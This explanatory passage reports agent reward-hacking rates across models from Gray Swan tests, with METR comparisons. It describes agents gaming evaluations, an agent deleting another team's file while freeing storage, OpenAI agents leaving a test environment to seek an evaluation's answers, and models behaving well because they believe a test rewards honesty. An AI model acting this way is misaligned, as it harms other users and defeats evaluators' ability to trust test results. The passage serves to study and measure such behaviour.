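In December 2026, news reports on new tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company, suggested that the problem was receding. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, each repeated five times. The table combines rates from that article and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

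| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

If each model made 125 attempts, Astra cheated once and each Claude model about five times, so their order could easily change if the test were repeated. The gap between them and the last two models is far too large to reverse so easily. The test also counts actions other than tampering, as when an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

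The figures compare companies at one moment and don't follow any company's models over time. In June 2026, METR had recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Five months later, an OpenAI model came first in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have reduced the problem in between, but the two tests' tasks and definitions differ too much to show this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment to look for an evaluation's answers elsewhere. The evaluation's designers would presumably not have included this route to a higher score in a causal influence diagram.

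A low rate of hacking has several possible causes. Developers may have removed ways to exploit the grader during training, or penalised hacking until the model stopped. A reward-seeking model might also behave well because it believes that the test rewards honesty, as the late o3 checkpoint did after reading the right documents. To distinguish these causes, evaluators would have to change what the model believes the test rewards and rerun the test.
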